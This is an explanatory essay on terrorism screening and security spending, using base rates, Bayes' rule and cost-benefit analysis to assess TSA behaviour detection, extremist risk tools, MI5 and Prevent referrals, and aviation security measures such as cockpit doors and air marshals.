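
The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried to pick out dangerous passengers by their behaviour. Its officers watched queues for signs of stress, fear or deception and gave passengers points for each one. They questioned and searched passengers with enough points, and referred those whose scores then rose further to the police. By 2012 about 3,000 officers were doing this at 176 airports, and the programme had cost about $900 million since 2007.

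The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined two years of records from 49 of the airports for its report *Aviation Security* (2013). Officers picked out about 61,000 passengers for questioning and passed about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6 per cent of those picked out. The recorded reasons for arrest included drugs, false documents, outstanding warrants and undeclared cash, but terrorism was not a category. Air marshals had forwarded 50 to 60 cases to other agencies to check for terrorist links, but TSA officials said they rarely, if ever, learned the results.

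A low hit rate does not by itself show that the method was bad. About 1.3 billion people passed through the 176 airports in those two years. If ten of them had been planning an attack, a method that was 99 per cent accurate would still have raised 13 million false alarms.

The more serious objection is that officers can learn very little from the signs. GAO reviewed four analyses covering more than 400 studies of lying and found that people who judge by behaviour are right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If that figure applies equally to liars and honest people, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 54 to 46, or about 1.2. It would turn odds of 1 to 600,000 into about 1 to 510,000.

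A 2011 study by the Department of Homeland Security found that the officers were between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to find a "high-risk" passenger, such as one with false papers. GAO objected that the officers knew which passengers had been selected at random and may have searched them less carefully. The randomly selected passengers also started with few points or none, so they were less likely to be referred to the police and arrested. The department called GAO's analysis misleading and rejected its advice to limit the programme's funding.

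Even if the study was right, it measured success at finding false papers and illegal items, and smugglers may not behave like bombers. If the highest figure did apply to bombers, and there were ten of them among 1.3 billion passengers, only about 1 in 2.5 million of the people flagged would be a bomber.

Homeland Security Newswire's *GAO* (2011) reports testimony that the programme also failed to identify terrorists at least 23 times as they boarded aircraft. Some of them may have had no attack planned for those flights, in which case they had little reason to look frightened.

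### Searching records for patterns

After 11 September, some American officials hoped that computers could find terrorists by searching travel, banking and phone records for suspicious patterns. The National Research Council concluded in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) that identifying terrorists automatically in this way was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal".

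Banks use similar methods successfully against credit card fraud, but they have millions of confirmed frauds to learn from, and a false alarm usually leads only to a phone call. There have been few terrorist attacks in rich countries, and the attackers prepared in different ways. Computers are far more powerful now than in 2008, but there are still few cases to train them on. Searching the contacts of a known suspect is more promising because it starts with a small group in which attackers are less rare.

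The Home Office is testing ways to spot people online who are at risk of radicalisation. It plans to offer them voluntary support, so a false alarm should do less harm than one that led to an arrest. The number of false alarms will still depend on how many people the Home Office screens.

### Risk tools for known extremists

Prison and probation staff assess people who are already known to be extremists, a group in which violence is much more common. One of their tools, the VERA-2R, lists 34 factors, including grievances, weapons training and family support for non-violence. The assessor rates each factor, then judges the overall risk as low, moderate or high. Australia uses the tool to help decide whether to keep terrorist offenders in detention after their sentences end.

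Belton and Cherney (2024), in *Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment*, applied a risk assessment tool to 50 Australian extremists whose histories they already knew. Of these, 37 had committed, attempted or planned violence and 13 had not. The tool rated 57 per cent of the violent group as high risk and correctly gave lower ratings to 69 per cent of the non-violent group.

Of the 25 people it rated as high risk, 84 per cent were violent. But 74 per cent of the whole sample were violent, so rating everyone as high risk would have been right nearly as often. The next table applies the same error rates to groups in which violence is rarer.

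| Violent people in the group | Violent people among those rated high risk |
|---|---|
| 74% (the Australian sample) | 84% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% |

The sample was too small to measure the tool's accuracy well. Belton and Cherney estimated a 63 per cent chance that it would rate a random violent extremist above a random non-violent one, with an interval from 46 to 81 per cent. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the tool could be useless or fairly good. The two researchers scored the cases separately and usually agreed, so the tool was at least consistent.

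Other tools have not been shown to predict who will attack, either. Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, reviewed 20 studies that had been published by the end of 2021 and covered six tools. In every study of how well a tool picked out attackers, the researchers already knew who had attacked. None of these studies assessed people first and then waited to see what they did. The reviewers think the tools are useful as checklists for planning support, but advise against relying on them alone for important security decisions.

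### Base rates that were lower than expected

Officials also misread a risk rating if they start from the wrong base rate. In November 2019 Usman Khan, who had been in prison for a terrorism offence, killed two people near London Bridge. Two months later Sudesh Amman stabbed two people in south London within a fortnight of leaving prison. Parliament quickly ended automatic early release for terrorist offenders.

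Some research suggested that such relapses were common. Altier, Boyle and Horgan studied 87 autobiographies by people involved in terrorism and found that roughly 60 per cent of departures from a group ended in a return. But people who write memoirs are not typical of those involved in terrorism, and rejoining a group is not the same as committing a new offence after prison.

Counts of released prisoners gave much lower figures. Six of the 196 terrorist offenders released in England and Wales between 2013 and 2019, or 3 per cent, were convicted of another terrorism offence. In *Overblown* (2020), Thomas Renard found a rate below 5 per cent among 557 people convicted of jihadist terrorism in Belgium. But American intelligence has classed about 17 per cent of former Guantánamo detainees as confirmed to have returned to terrorism or insurgency, and many of the detainees went to countries at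 war.

The British figure may be somewhat too low. Some of the 196 had been free for only a short time, and a count of convictions leaves out attackers who die, as Khan did. Police and probation officers also supervise released terrorists closely, so the figure does not show what would happen without supervision.

At the error rates Belton and Cherney found, a prisoner whom a tool like the VERA-2R rates as high risk has a 73 per cent chance of reoffending if the base rate is 60 per cent, but only a 5 or 6 per cent chance if the base rate is 3 per cent.

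Estimates for foreign fighters fell even further. In 2013 Thomas Hegghammer calculated that, between 1990 and 2010, at most one in nine Western jihadists who went abroad to fight came back and joined a plot in the West. People often quoted that figure as a forecast when thousands of Europeans left for Syria. In 2015 Hegghammer and Petter Nesser put the rate for Syria at about 1 in 360. If 900 people left a country to fight, the first rate would mean up to 100 plotters and the second would mean two or three.

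Hegghammer and Nesser published their estimate a few months before the Paris attacks of November 2015, in which a team that included men who had returned from Syria killed 130 people. Only a few of the thousands who had left for Syria took part, so the attacks did not raise the rate much, but they showed that a group with a low base rate can still cause a large expected loss.

### "Known to the authorities"

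After an attack, journalists often discover that the attacker was known to the police or the security services. To judge whether the authorities blundered, we also need to know how many other people were known to them and never carried out an attack.

After the 2017 attacks, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, reported in *Publication of David Anderson QC's report on the terrorist attacks* that it had more than 3,000 people under active investigation and had investigated more than 20,000 in the past. It had at some point investigated three of that spring's attackers, one each from Westminster, Manchester Arena and London Bridge. Three out of 23,000 is about 1 in 7,700.

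If half of a year's attackers come from a list of 23,000 people in a country of 66 million, someone on the list is nearly 3,000 times as likely to attack as someone who is not. That makes the list a good place to look for attackers, though being on it is still a poor reason to detain someone.

The list has since grown. *Terrorism in the UK* (Kadher, 2020) cites a government report that put the total above 43,000. Counter Terrorism Policing, the national police network, says it and MI5 now have more than 800 live investigations, involving thousands of suspects. They can't watch everyone on the list. If following one person day and night took 20 officers, following 43,000 would take 860,000, several times the number of police officers in Britain.

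MI5 therefore has to close cases. It investigates whether somebody is planning an attack and closes the case if not, Gardham writes in The Spectator. It had closed its case on Salman Abedi before he killed 22 people at Manchester Arena. Abedi had been in direct or indirect contact with at least six people of interest to MI5, and victims' families said it had failed to see how the evidence was adding up. Judging that criticism requires knowing how many other people had similar contacts and never attacked anyone.

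The official inquiry examined what MI5 had done with particular pieces of intelligence and found "a realistic possibility that actionable intelligence could have been obtained", as MI5's *Response to Manchester Arena Inquiry report* acknowledges. This is more useful than the fact that Abedi was known to MI5, because it identifies something MI5 could have done differently with what it had at the time.

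### The Southport referrals

In July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. His school had referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021, and each time the police closed the case without sending it to Channel. The public inquiry's first report, published in April 2026, concluded that the attack "could and should have been prevented" if his parents and state agencies had acted (Michigan Public, 2026).

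Hindsight explains some of the attention to those referrals, but the inquiry also found errors that could be recognized without knowing the outcome. *The Southport Inquiry*, Mahmood's statement to Parliament as home secretary, said that police had turned him down because he had no fixed ideology, contrary to the guidance at the time. They had also considered each referral separately instead of treating the risk as cumulative. Other agencies knew that he had carried a knife in public and had a conviction for a violent assault, but none of them brought all the information together.

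Bayes' rule supports the criticism about separate referrals. Suppose 1 in 100,000 teenagers will commit such an attack, and those teenagers are ten times as likely to be referred as others. One referral raises the chance that a teenager will attack to about 1 in 10,000, and three independent referrals raise it to about 1 in 100. Three referrals from the same school about the same behaviour raise it less, though referrals about new incidents raise it more than repeated complaints do.

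Even at a 1 in 100 chance, 99 of every 100 such teenagers would never commit an attack. That chance is high enough to justify mentoring and a careful look at what a boy does online, but far too low to justify locking him up. Channel might not have stopped him either. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP David Amess in 2021, had entered Channel after a referral in 2014. He hid his beliefs from his mentor at their first meeting, and officials never arranged another. Lord Anderson thinks even a well-run programme might not have prevented the murder.

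The Home Office now requires a senior police officer to approve closing any repeat referral. It has also made clear that a person can enter Prevent without an identifiable ideology. An earlier reviewer, William Shawcross, had complained that too many referrals were of doubtful relevance to terrorism. In 2023–24, 44 per cent of referrals involved no ideology or terrorism risk. Excluding people without an ideology would reduce false alarms, but it would also have excluded the Southport attacker. The inquiry's second phase, due to report in spring 2027, is examining how the state should deal with people who are fixated on violence.

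### When false alarms are worth accepting

Defenders of screening can accept this arithmetic and still argue that a low hit rate is fine if checking an alarm imposes little burden and the harm from an attack is great. In the earlier example, the test is right about 1 in every 6,000 people it flags. If each attacker would kill ten people and a short interview would stop half of the attackers, the authorities would save one life for every 1,200 interviews. At 13 minutes each, the average time for a TSA referral, those interviews would take 260 hours, which most people would probably think worthwhile. If the authorities instead detained every flagged person for a year, and that also stopped half of the attackers, each life saved would require 1,200 years of detention, nearly all of it served by harmless people.

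The argument for screening holds only if the test works. If officers' judgements were right only 54 per cent of the time, they would have to interview about 100,000 people to save one life, and they would flag nearly half the population. Many false alarms also make the people who check them less careful, as happened at the Y-12 nuclear site, where alarms were neglected.

Screening makes everybody a little safer, but its false alarms harm the people it wrongly flags. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues list surveillance, stigma and unnecessarily long sentences among the harms of overestimating risk. Underestimating risk can mean new victims.

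Errors can also fall more heavily on some groups. GAO describes a 2010 study of a similar airport programme in another country, where officers were more likely to send passengers for further questioning if they had been chosen for their behaviour than if they had been chosen at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers chosen for their behaviour with others of similar physical appearance. They attributed the original difference mainly to profiling.

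Many of the people referred to Prevent are children. The median age at referral in 2023–24 was 16, and 40 per cent of those whose age was known were between 11 and 15. Several UN bodies have accused the programme of discriminating against Muslims. Lord Anderson finds this hard to reconcile with the referral figures, in which 13 per cent of cases involved Islamist extremism and 19 per cent the extreme right. Whether 13 per cent is disproportionate depends partly on the comparison. It looks high against the Muslim share of the population of England and Wales, which is about 6 or 7 per cent, but low against the Islamist share of terrorism prisoners, which was 63 per cent in 2024. Neither comparison shows how many referrals were justified.

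A mistaken referral has milder consequences than some critics suggest. Most support requires consent, and taking part in Channel does not appear on employers' criminal record checks. However, police keep referral records for at least six years after closing a case, and MI5 can obtain information from the programme when national security requires it.

Harsh treatment of people who are wrongly flagged can also weaken screening by discouraging people from making reports. The public sent 25,000 reports to Britain's anti-terrorism hotline and website in 2025, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Latest terrorism-related arrest data released*. A mother who expects the police to help her son is more likely to report him than one who expects them to arrest him, and without her report, officials may never examine him.

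## When is a security measure worth its cost?

A security measure pays for itself if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost, including delays, false alarms and other side effects. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, write this as an equation:

net benefit = p × L × R − C

Here p is the annual probability of an attack that would succeed without the measure, L is the loss from that attack, R is the share of the risk that the measure removes, and C is the measure's annual cost. Setting the net benefit to zero gives the break-even probability, C / (L × R).

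*Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security often calculates the break-even point because it struggles to predict how a rule will affect the chance of an attack. With this method, officials don't have to estimate p, but they still need R, which can be just as uncertain.

### The whole budget

Mueller and Stewart applied the rule to all domestic counterterrorism in the United States, which cost about $115 billion a year around 2017, excluding overseas military operations and nearly $50 billion in indirect costs. They estimated the loss from each of several attacks, deliberately choosing high figures. The last column shows $115 billion divided by each loss.

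| Attack | Deaths | Value of lives lost | Total loss | Attacks to prevent each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2001 | 2,975 | $25 billion | $250 billion | 0.46 |
| London, 2005 | 52 | $400 million | $5 billion | 23 |
| Boston Marathon, 2013 | 3 | $25 million | $500 million | 230 |
| Orlando, 2016 | 49 | $370 million | $425 million | 271 |

To justify the budget, the authorities would have to prevent an attack like 11 September about once every two years, an attack like the London bombings about twice a month, or any mix of attacks with the same total loss.

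Most of the estimated losses come from what happens after an attack. In the table, the Boston attack has a higher estimated loss than the Orlando attack, although far fewer people died in Boston, because the police shut down the city. Deaths make up only a tenth of the loss from 11 September. The largest part is economic disruption, which Mueller and Stewart estimate at $55 billion to $200 billion.

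Their test compares the whole budget with spending nothing, which nobody proposes. Whether or not the budget passes, some of its measures may be excellent and others useless.

### What would justify $115 billion?

Clauset and Woodard's main estimate was a 30 per cent chance of at least one attack on the scale of 11 September worldwide over 40 years, or about 0.9 per cent a year. Even if every such attack hit the United States, the expected loss would be only about $2.2 billion a year. The chance is some fifty times too low to justify the budget on those attacks alone. Their least certain estimate, from the Global Terrorism Database, had an interval reaching 85 per cent over 38 years, or about 5 per cent a year, which is still only a tenth of the chance needed to justify it.

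However, the historical rate already reflects past prevention, while the rule requires the rate without it. If defences stop nine out of ten attacks, the historical rate includes only the one that succeeds. The table assumes that 0.9 per cent a year is the rate of attacks that get through.

| Share of attacks stopped | Attacks prevented | Value of prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 every 113 years | $2.2 billion a year |
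| 90% | 1 every 12 or 13 years | $20 billion a year |
| 98% | 1 every 2.3 years | $109 billion a year |

Defences would therefore have to stop slightly more than 98 per cent of attacks on this scale. That would mean dozens of failed attempts for every success, far more than the record of foiled plots contains. Deterrence could have prevented some plots from starting, but it would have to account for nearly all of the attacks averted.

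The historical rate is more useful for judging the extra security spending since 2001 than for judging security spending as a whole. Most of the 40 years it covers came before that increase, so it largely reflects earlier, weaker defences. If attackers have not become more numerous or capable, it is a rough estimate of the danger without the extra spending, but not of the danger in a country with no police or intelligence services.

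Counting smaller attacks strengthens the case for the budget, but not enough to justify it. Mueller and Stewart counted 97 foiled Islamist plots, or about six a year. Stopping them was worth $30 billion a year if each would have done as much damage as the London bombings, or $3 billion if each would have resembled the Boston bombing.

The remaining possibility is that a much larger attack could justify the budget. At a probability of 0.9 per cent a year, it would have to cause a loss of about $13 trillion, roughly two-fifths of a year's American output. A nuclear attack could come closer to justifying the budget if its probability were higher. Bunn's model put the chance of one somewhere in the world at 3.4 per cent a year. If it killed 100,000 people, the expected loss from deaths alone would be $48 billion a year at $14.2 million a life, and damage and disruption would add much more. With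 Mueller's odds, the expected loss would be close to zero.

The case for spending $115 billion a year therefore depends heavily on the chance of a nuclear or biological attack, which is where the evidence is weakest. Someone who accepts Bunn's figure also has a reason to spend the money differently, because guarding uranium would do more to prevent a nuclear attack than searching hand luggage.

Weighing a measure's benefits against its costs becomes less reliable when the potential losses are catastrophic. Martin and Pindyck warn in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* that considering huge catastrophes one at a time can lead to policies that are far from optimal. A country might find that preventing nuclear terrorism, a pandemic and several other disasters each looks worthwhile, but paying for all of them would leave it much poorer, so it has to compare them with each other.

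### Should a terrorism death count for more?

Governments usually derive the value of a statistical life from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. People may care more about preventing deaths from terrorism than other deaths, because they dread terrorism and cannot control it. In research funded by the Department of Homeland Security, Robinson and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of how the type of risk affects the value people place on reducing it. They concluded that preventing a terrorism death might be worth up to twice the standard figure, which was $6.5 million at the time.

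The evidence for doubling is mixed. In a Swedish study, people valued safety in the air twice as highly as safety in a taxi, but other studies found no difference in how people valued protection from cancer and from car crashes. A Japanese study found that people valued preventing a death from a nuclear accident 60 times as highly as preventing one from ordinary power generation. Robinson and colleagues set that result aside because people seemed to have ignored how unlikely such an accident was.

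Only one of the 15 studies asked about terrorism. The economist Kip Viscusi reminded 1,108 Americans how many people had died on 11 September, then asked them to choose between policies that cost the same but saved different numbers of people from terrorism or traffic accidents. They valued preventing the two kinds of death about equally, and nearly twice as much as preventing deaths from natural disasters. According to Vanderbilt Law School, where Viscusi teaches, traffic posed the greater personal risk. Self-interest may therefore have raised the value people placed on road safety and hidden some extra concern about terrorism.

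Doubling the value placed on each life makes little difference to the estimated loss from the largest attacks. It raises the loss from 11 September from $250 billion to $275 billion, so the authorities would have to prevent one such attack every 2.4 years, instead of every 2.2, to justify the spending. It nearly doubles the loss from the Orlando attack, because deaths account for most of that total. Analysts who double the value because people dread terrorism would count the same fear twice if they also included it under indirect costs.

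Viscusi has declined to judge whether American spending after 11 September was sensible. "We don't have very good numbers on what these risks are," he told an interviewer from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. *Viscusi on Risk Analysis of Terrorism*, a post on the economics blog Bet On It, calls this agnosticism strange for someone who has spent decades documenting wasteful regulation. Viscusi is right about the data, but break-even analysis is meant for cases where the risks are poorly known.

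### Fear and civil order

Anderson objects that comparing average death rates ends the analysis too early, because people who conclude that lightning is more dangerous than terrorism won't bother to work out what a security measure could achieve. The equation avoids this problem by using the chance and cost of a particular attack. The damage to civil order that worries Anderson and Fox belongs in L, though nobody has a good way to put a monetary value on it.

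Mueller and Stewart reply that fear has changed Americans' lives less than many people assume. Since 2002, about a quarter of Americans have told pollsters that the attacks of 11 September 2001 permanently changed the way they live. But the share satisfied with their safety from physical harm was 88 per cent before the attacks and slightly higher afterwards. Cinema attendance rose from 1.42 billion in 2000 to 1.64 billion in 2002, and Americans took more overnight leisure trips. Air travel, an important exception, took more than three years to recover.

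Other cities recovered faster. Tourism in Manchester fell after the 2017 bombing but was back to normal by the end of the year. Hotel occupancy in Orlando was slightly higher in early 2017 than in early 2016, before the nightclub shooting.

These figures are good evidence that a rich country can absorb an isolated attack, but weaker evidence that it can absorb repeated attacks, the case Fox and Anderson have in mind when they warn about civil order. Because the figures describe the whole population, they could also hide serious harm to particular groups, such as Muslims who faced hostility after 11 September.

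Fox's other objection, that bathtubs are useful and terrorists are not, matters less once the analysis counts what each measure sacrifices. Banning baths would save lives but would also deprive everyone of baths. Mueller and Stewart make the same point about cars, noting that a 13-mile-an-hour speed limit would prevent most road deaths but almost everyone would reject it. Preventing terrorism does not itself sacrifice anything useful, but security measures take money and time and reduce privacy. C in the equation includes these sacrifices, so they are no reason to value the lives saved differently.

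### Overreaction as a cost

Jennie Easterly and Joshua Geltzer, former counterterrorism officials in the Obama administration, argue that terrorism deserves attention as long as people's reactions to it disrupt politics and foreign policy. If an attack is likely to provoke a disastrous war, preventing the attack also prevents the war.

Suppose another attack like 11 September had a 50 per cent chance of provoking a war that cost $3 trillion. The expected loss from the attack would rise from $250 billion to $1.75 trillion, and the break-even probability for the whole budget would fall from 46 to about 7 per cent a year. Clauset and Woodard's estimate would then be about a seventh of the break-even probability, instead of a fiftieth.

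Mueller and Stewart reply that governments choose to overreact. After a suicide bomber killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon in 1983, President Ronald Reagan eventually withdrew the troops, and he won re-election in 1984. The United States responded to the Lockerbie bombing, which killed 187 Americans, mostly with patient police work. Public support for invading Iraq rose after 11 September but fell back to about its earlier level within months, and President George W. Bush's campaign for the war in 2002 and 2003 hardly increased it.

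They also cite France's response to the 2015 Paris attacks as police work. That is too generous, because France declared a state of emergency that lasted nearly two years and stepped up its bombing in Syria.

Politicians may also exaggerate the danger to their own careers. In 2007 Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, told people worried about terrorism to "get a life", and he still won re-election. In a paper for the Cato Institute, Mueller and Stewart argue that officials worry too much about how the public would react to relaxing measures that cost more than they are worth. In at least one apparent counterexample, Spain's governing party lost an election three days after the Madrid bombings, though many voters were angry that it had blamed Basque separatists.

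These cases show that restraint is possible, but an official planning a budget also has to consider how likely it is. If the next president would probably start a war, the expected cost of that war is real, even if starting it would be foolish. Oddly, counting that cost means that a government with worse judgement can justify spending more on prevention. Restraint might prevent the war far more cheaply than another $100 billion of security.

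Spending more has not clearly reassured the public either. The United States increased domestic security spending by a total of well over $1 trillion after 2001, yet many Americans continued to tell pollsters they felt no safer from terrorism than before the attacks.

### Acceptable risk

Mueller and Stewart took their threshold for acceptable risk from bodies such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission and planners in New South Wales. These bodies all set a limit of about 1 in a million a year for people living near hazardous sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's limit for accidental deaths near a reactor is equivalent to 1 in 2 million. A review of 132 American decisions about cancer-causing substances found that regulators always acted when the annual risk was above 1 in 700,000.

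In the United States, an annual fatality risk of 1 in a million means about 340 deaths a year. An attack that killed 3,000 people would have to happen about once every nine years to reach that average. Under the threshold, such attacks count the same as 340 separate deaths every year, even though one huge attack could do far more economic and political damage.

Readers of Schneier on Security's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* also pointed out that the risk of dying on American roads is high enough to count as unacceptable, yet nobody proposes closing the roads. People evidently take benefits and the cost of prevention into account. Mueller and Stewart do too, since they allow precautions against an acceptable risk if these are very cheap. The threshold for acceptable risk is a reasonable way to decide which risks to examine first, but each measure still needs its own comparison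 of costs and benefits.

### Cockpit doors and air marshals

Two measures against hijacking differ widely in their cost per life saved. Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008) quotes an earlier paper by Stewart and Mueller, which estimated that reinforced cockpit doors cut the risk by 16.67 per cent for $40 million a year and that armed air marshals cut it by 1.67 per cent for $900 million a year. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Infowarrior's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of US Aviation Security*, puts the cost per life saved at $800,000 for the doors and $180 million for the marshals.

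Both figures imply that about 300 lives a year were at stake, equivalent to one attack like 11 September every decade, which is a high rate. If the chance of such an attack were 0.9 per cent a year, the doors would cost about $9 million per life saved, still below the current $14.2 million threshold, and the marshals about $2 billion, far above it. The conclusion about both measures therefore holds even if the danger is much lower than assumed, although the estimate for the doors leaves out side effects such as the Germanwings crash.

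In 2013 Stewart and Mueller examined what other measures would add once the cockpit doors were in place. They assumed that each of 11 checks before boarding had a 10 per cent chance of stopping a hijacker, so the chance of passing all of them was 0.9^11, or about 31 per cent. After allowing for passengers, crew and the cockpit door, they estimated that existing security would stop 93 per cent of attempts. Any new measure could only reduce the remaining 7 per cent or so.

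The table compares air marshals with armed pilots and with secondary barriers, which are lightweight gates that block the aisle when the cockpit door opens during a flight. It uses an assumed cost of $50 billion for a successful attack.

| Measure | Annual cost | Extra share of attempts stopped | Break-even rate of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5% | 1 every 200 years |
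| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | 1 every 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 a year |

Air marshals are poor value for money because they are on few flights. Stewart and Mueller assumed that a marshal would almost always stop a hijacking but would be on board only 10 per cent of flights, twice the share most reports suggested. With barriers on every aircraft and twice as many armed pilots, keeping all the marshals instead of a quarter of them would stop only another 0.1 per cent of attempts, at a cost of $900 million a year. The extra spending would be worthwhile only if there were at least 18 hijacking attempts a year.

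The probabilities are largely judgements, and the calculation treats the layers as independent. But the gap between barriers and marshals is so large that even substantial errors would not reverse their ranking. In 2023 the Federal Aviation Administration required secondary barriers on newly built airliners.

An unusually risk-averse government might still keep the marshals. *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) cites the pair's earlier finding that a very risk-averse official would have a 48 per cent chance of preferring to keep them even if the chance of an attack were only 1 per cent a year. Under American guidance, agencies should use expected values instead, because a government can absorb losses that would ruin a person or a small firm.

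### Airport checkpoints

The 2018 study assessed which measures against a passenger carrying a bomb were worth their cost. It assumed one serious attempt every six or seven years and a loss of $25 billion if the bomb destroyed an aircraft. The ratio in the table is the benefit per dollar spent.

| Measure | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Police and FBI task forces | $0.69 |
| Bomb-sniffing dogs | $0.44 |
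| No-fly list and passenger checks | $0.31 |
| Checkpoint screening | $0.15 |
| Intelligence | $0.12 |
| Behaviour detection officers | $0.05 |
| Air marshals | $0.02 |

Every measure in the table costs more than it saves. Stewart and Mueller still consider the task forces and dogs acceptable because Stewart and Mueller require only 33 cents of benefit per dollar spent, following British safety guidance that allows costs to exceed benefits by a modest factor. The study's clearest successes were resistance by passengers and crew, which costs almost nothing, and PreCheck, which gives low-risk travellers a quicker search.

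The result for checkpoints is less certain than the ranking suggests, because the study assumes that removing them would not lead to more attempts. It estimates that a bomber's chance of success would rise from about 7 to 10 per cent without checkpoints. It attributes half the cost of screening to deterrence, and leaves out both that cost and the benefits of deterrence.

Including deterrence could reverse the result. Screening against bombs costs about $1.75 billion a year, including the half assigned to deterrence. Under the study's other assumptions, that cost would be justified if closing the checkpoints raised the number of attempts to about three every four years. Such an increase is possible, since hijackings fell sharply after screening began in 1973, although many of the earlier hijackers wanted money or transport. The deterrence argument is much weaker for air marshals, because attackers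 know that most flights don't carry one.

Even if existing aviation security is worth its cost, expanding it may not be. Israel questions every passenger and puts marshals on every flight, which costs about ten times as much per passenger as American security. Stewart and Mueller estimate that copying this approach would raise American aviation security spending from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, and the share of bombing attempts stopped from 93 per cent to between 97 and 98 per cent.

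### Deaths on the roads

Many Americans avoided flying after 11 September and drove instead, which is much more dangerous over the same distance. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,600 extra road deaths in the following 12 months, six times the number of people who died aboard the hijacked aircraft. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in total. An earlier version of their study, as summarised by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, estimated 344 a month and about 2,170 in total.

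The estimates differ because researchers have to infer how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks, using earlier trends, the weather and other conditions. Driving increased in late 2001, and deaths rose most in the states where it increased most, which supports the explanation that extra driving caused additional deaths. But stress may also have made people drive worse. After the Madrid bombings, Spaniards avoided trains without driving more, and road deaths did not rise, so the effect depends partly on how people usually travel.

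These deaths strengthen the case for preventing attacks. Valued at $14.2 million each, 2,300 deaths would add about $33 billion to the loss from the 11 September attacks.

Deaths caused by airport security count against it. Queues and fees make flying less attractive, especially for short trips, so some passengers drive instead. Mueller and Stewart estimate that this causes 400 or more extra road deaths a year, while an essay quoted in Schneier on Security's *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (2013) gives a figure of 500 or more. Both estimates rely on research by Blalock and colleagues into air travel soon after 2001. The number could be much lower now that passengers are used to the checks.

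If the delays cause 500 deaths a year, they would kill about as many people in six years as died on 11 September. The security measures that cause the delays would have to prevent an attack of that size every six years just to offset those deaths, without counting their financial cost. Shorter queues could therefore save lives even if they did nothing to stop terrorists. PreCheck lanes can handle about twice as many passengers an hour as standard lanes, and Stewart and Mueller estimate that the programme also makes a bomber slightly more likely to be caught, because officers can spend more time on other passengers.
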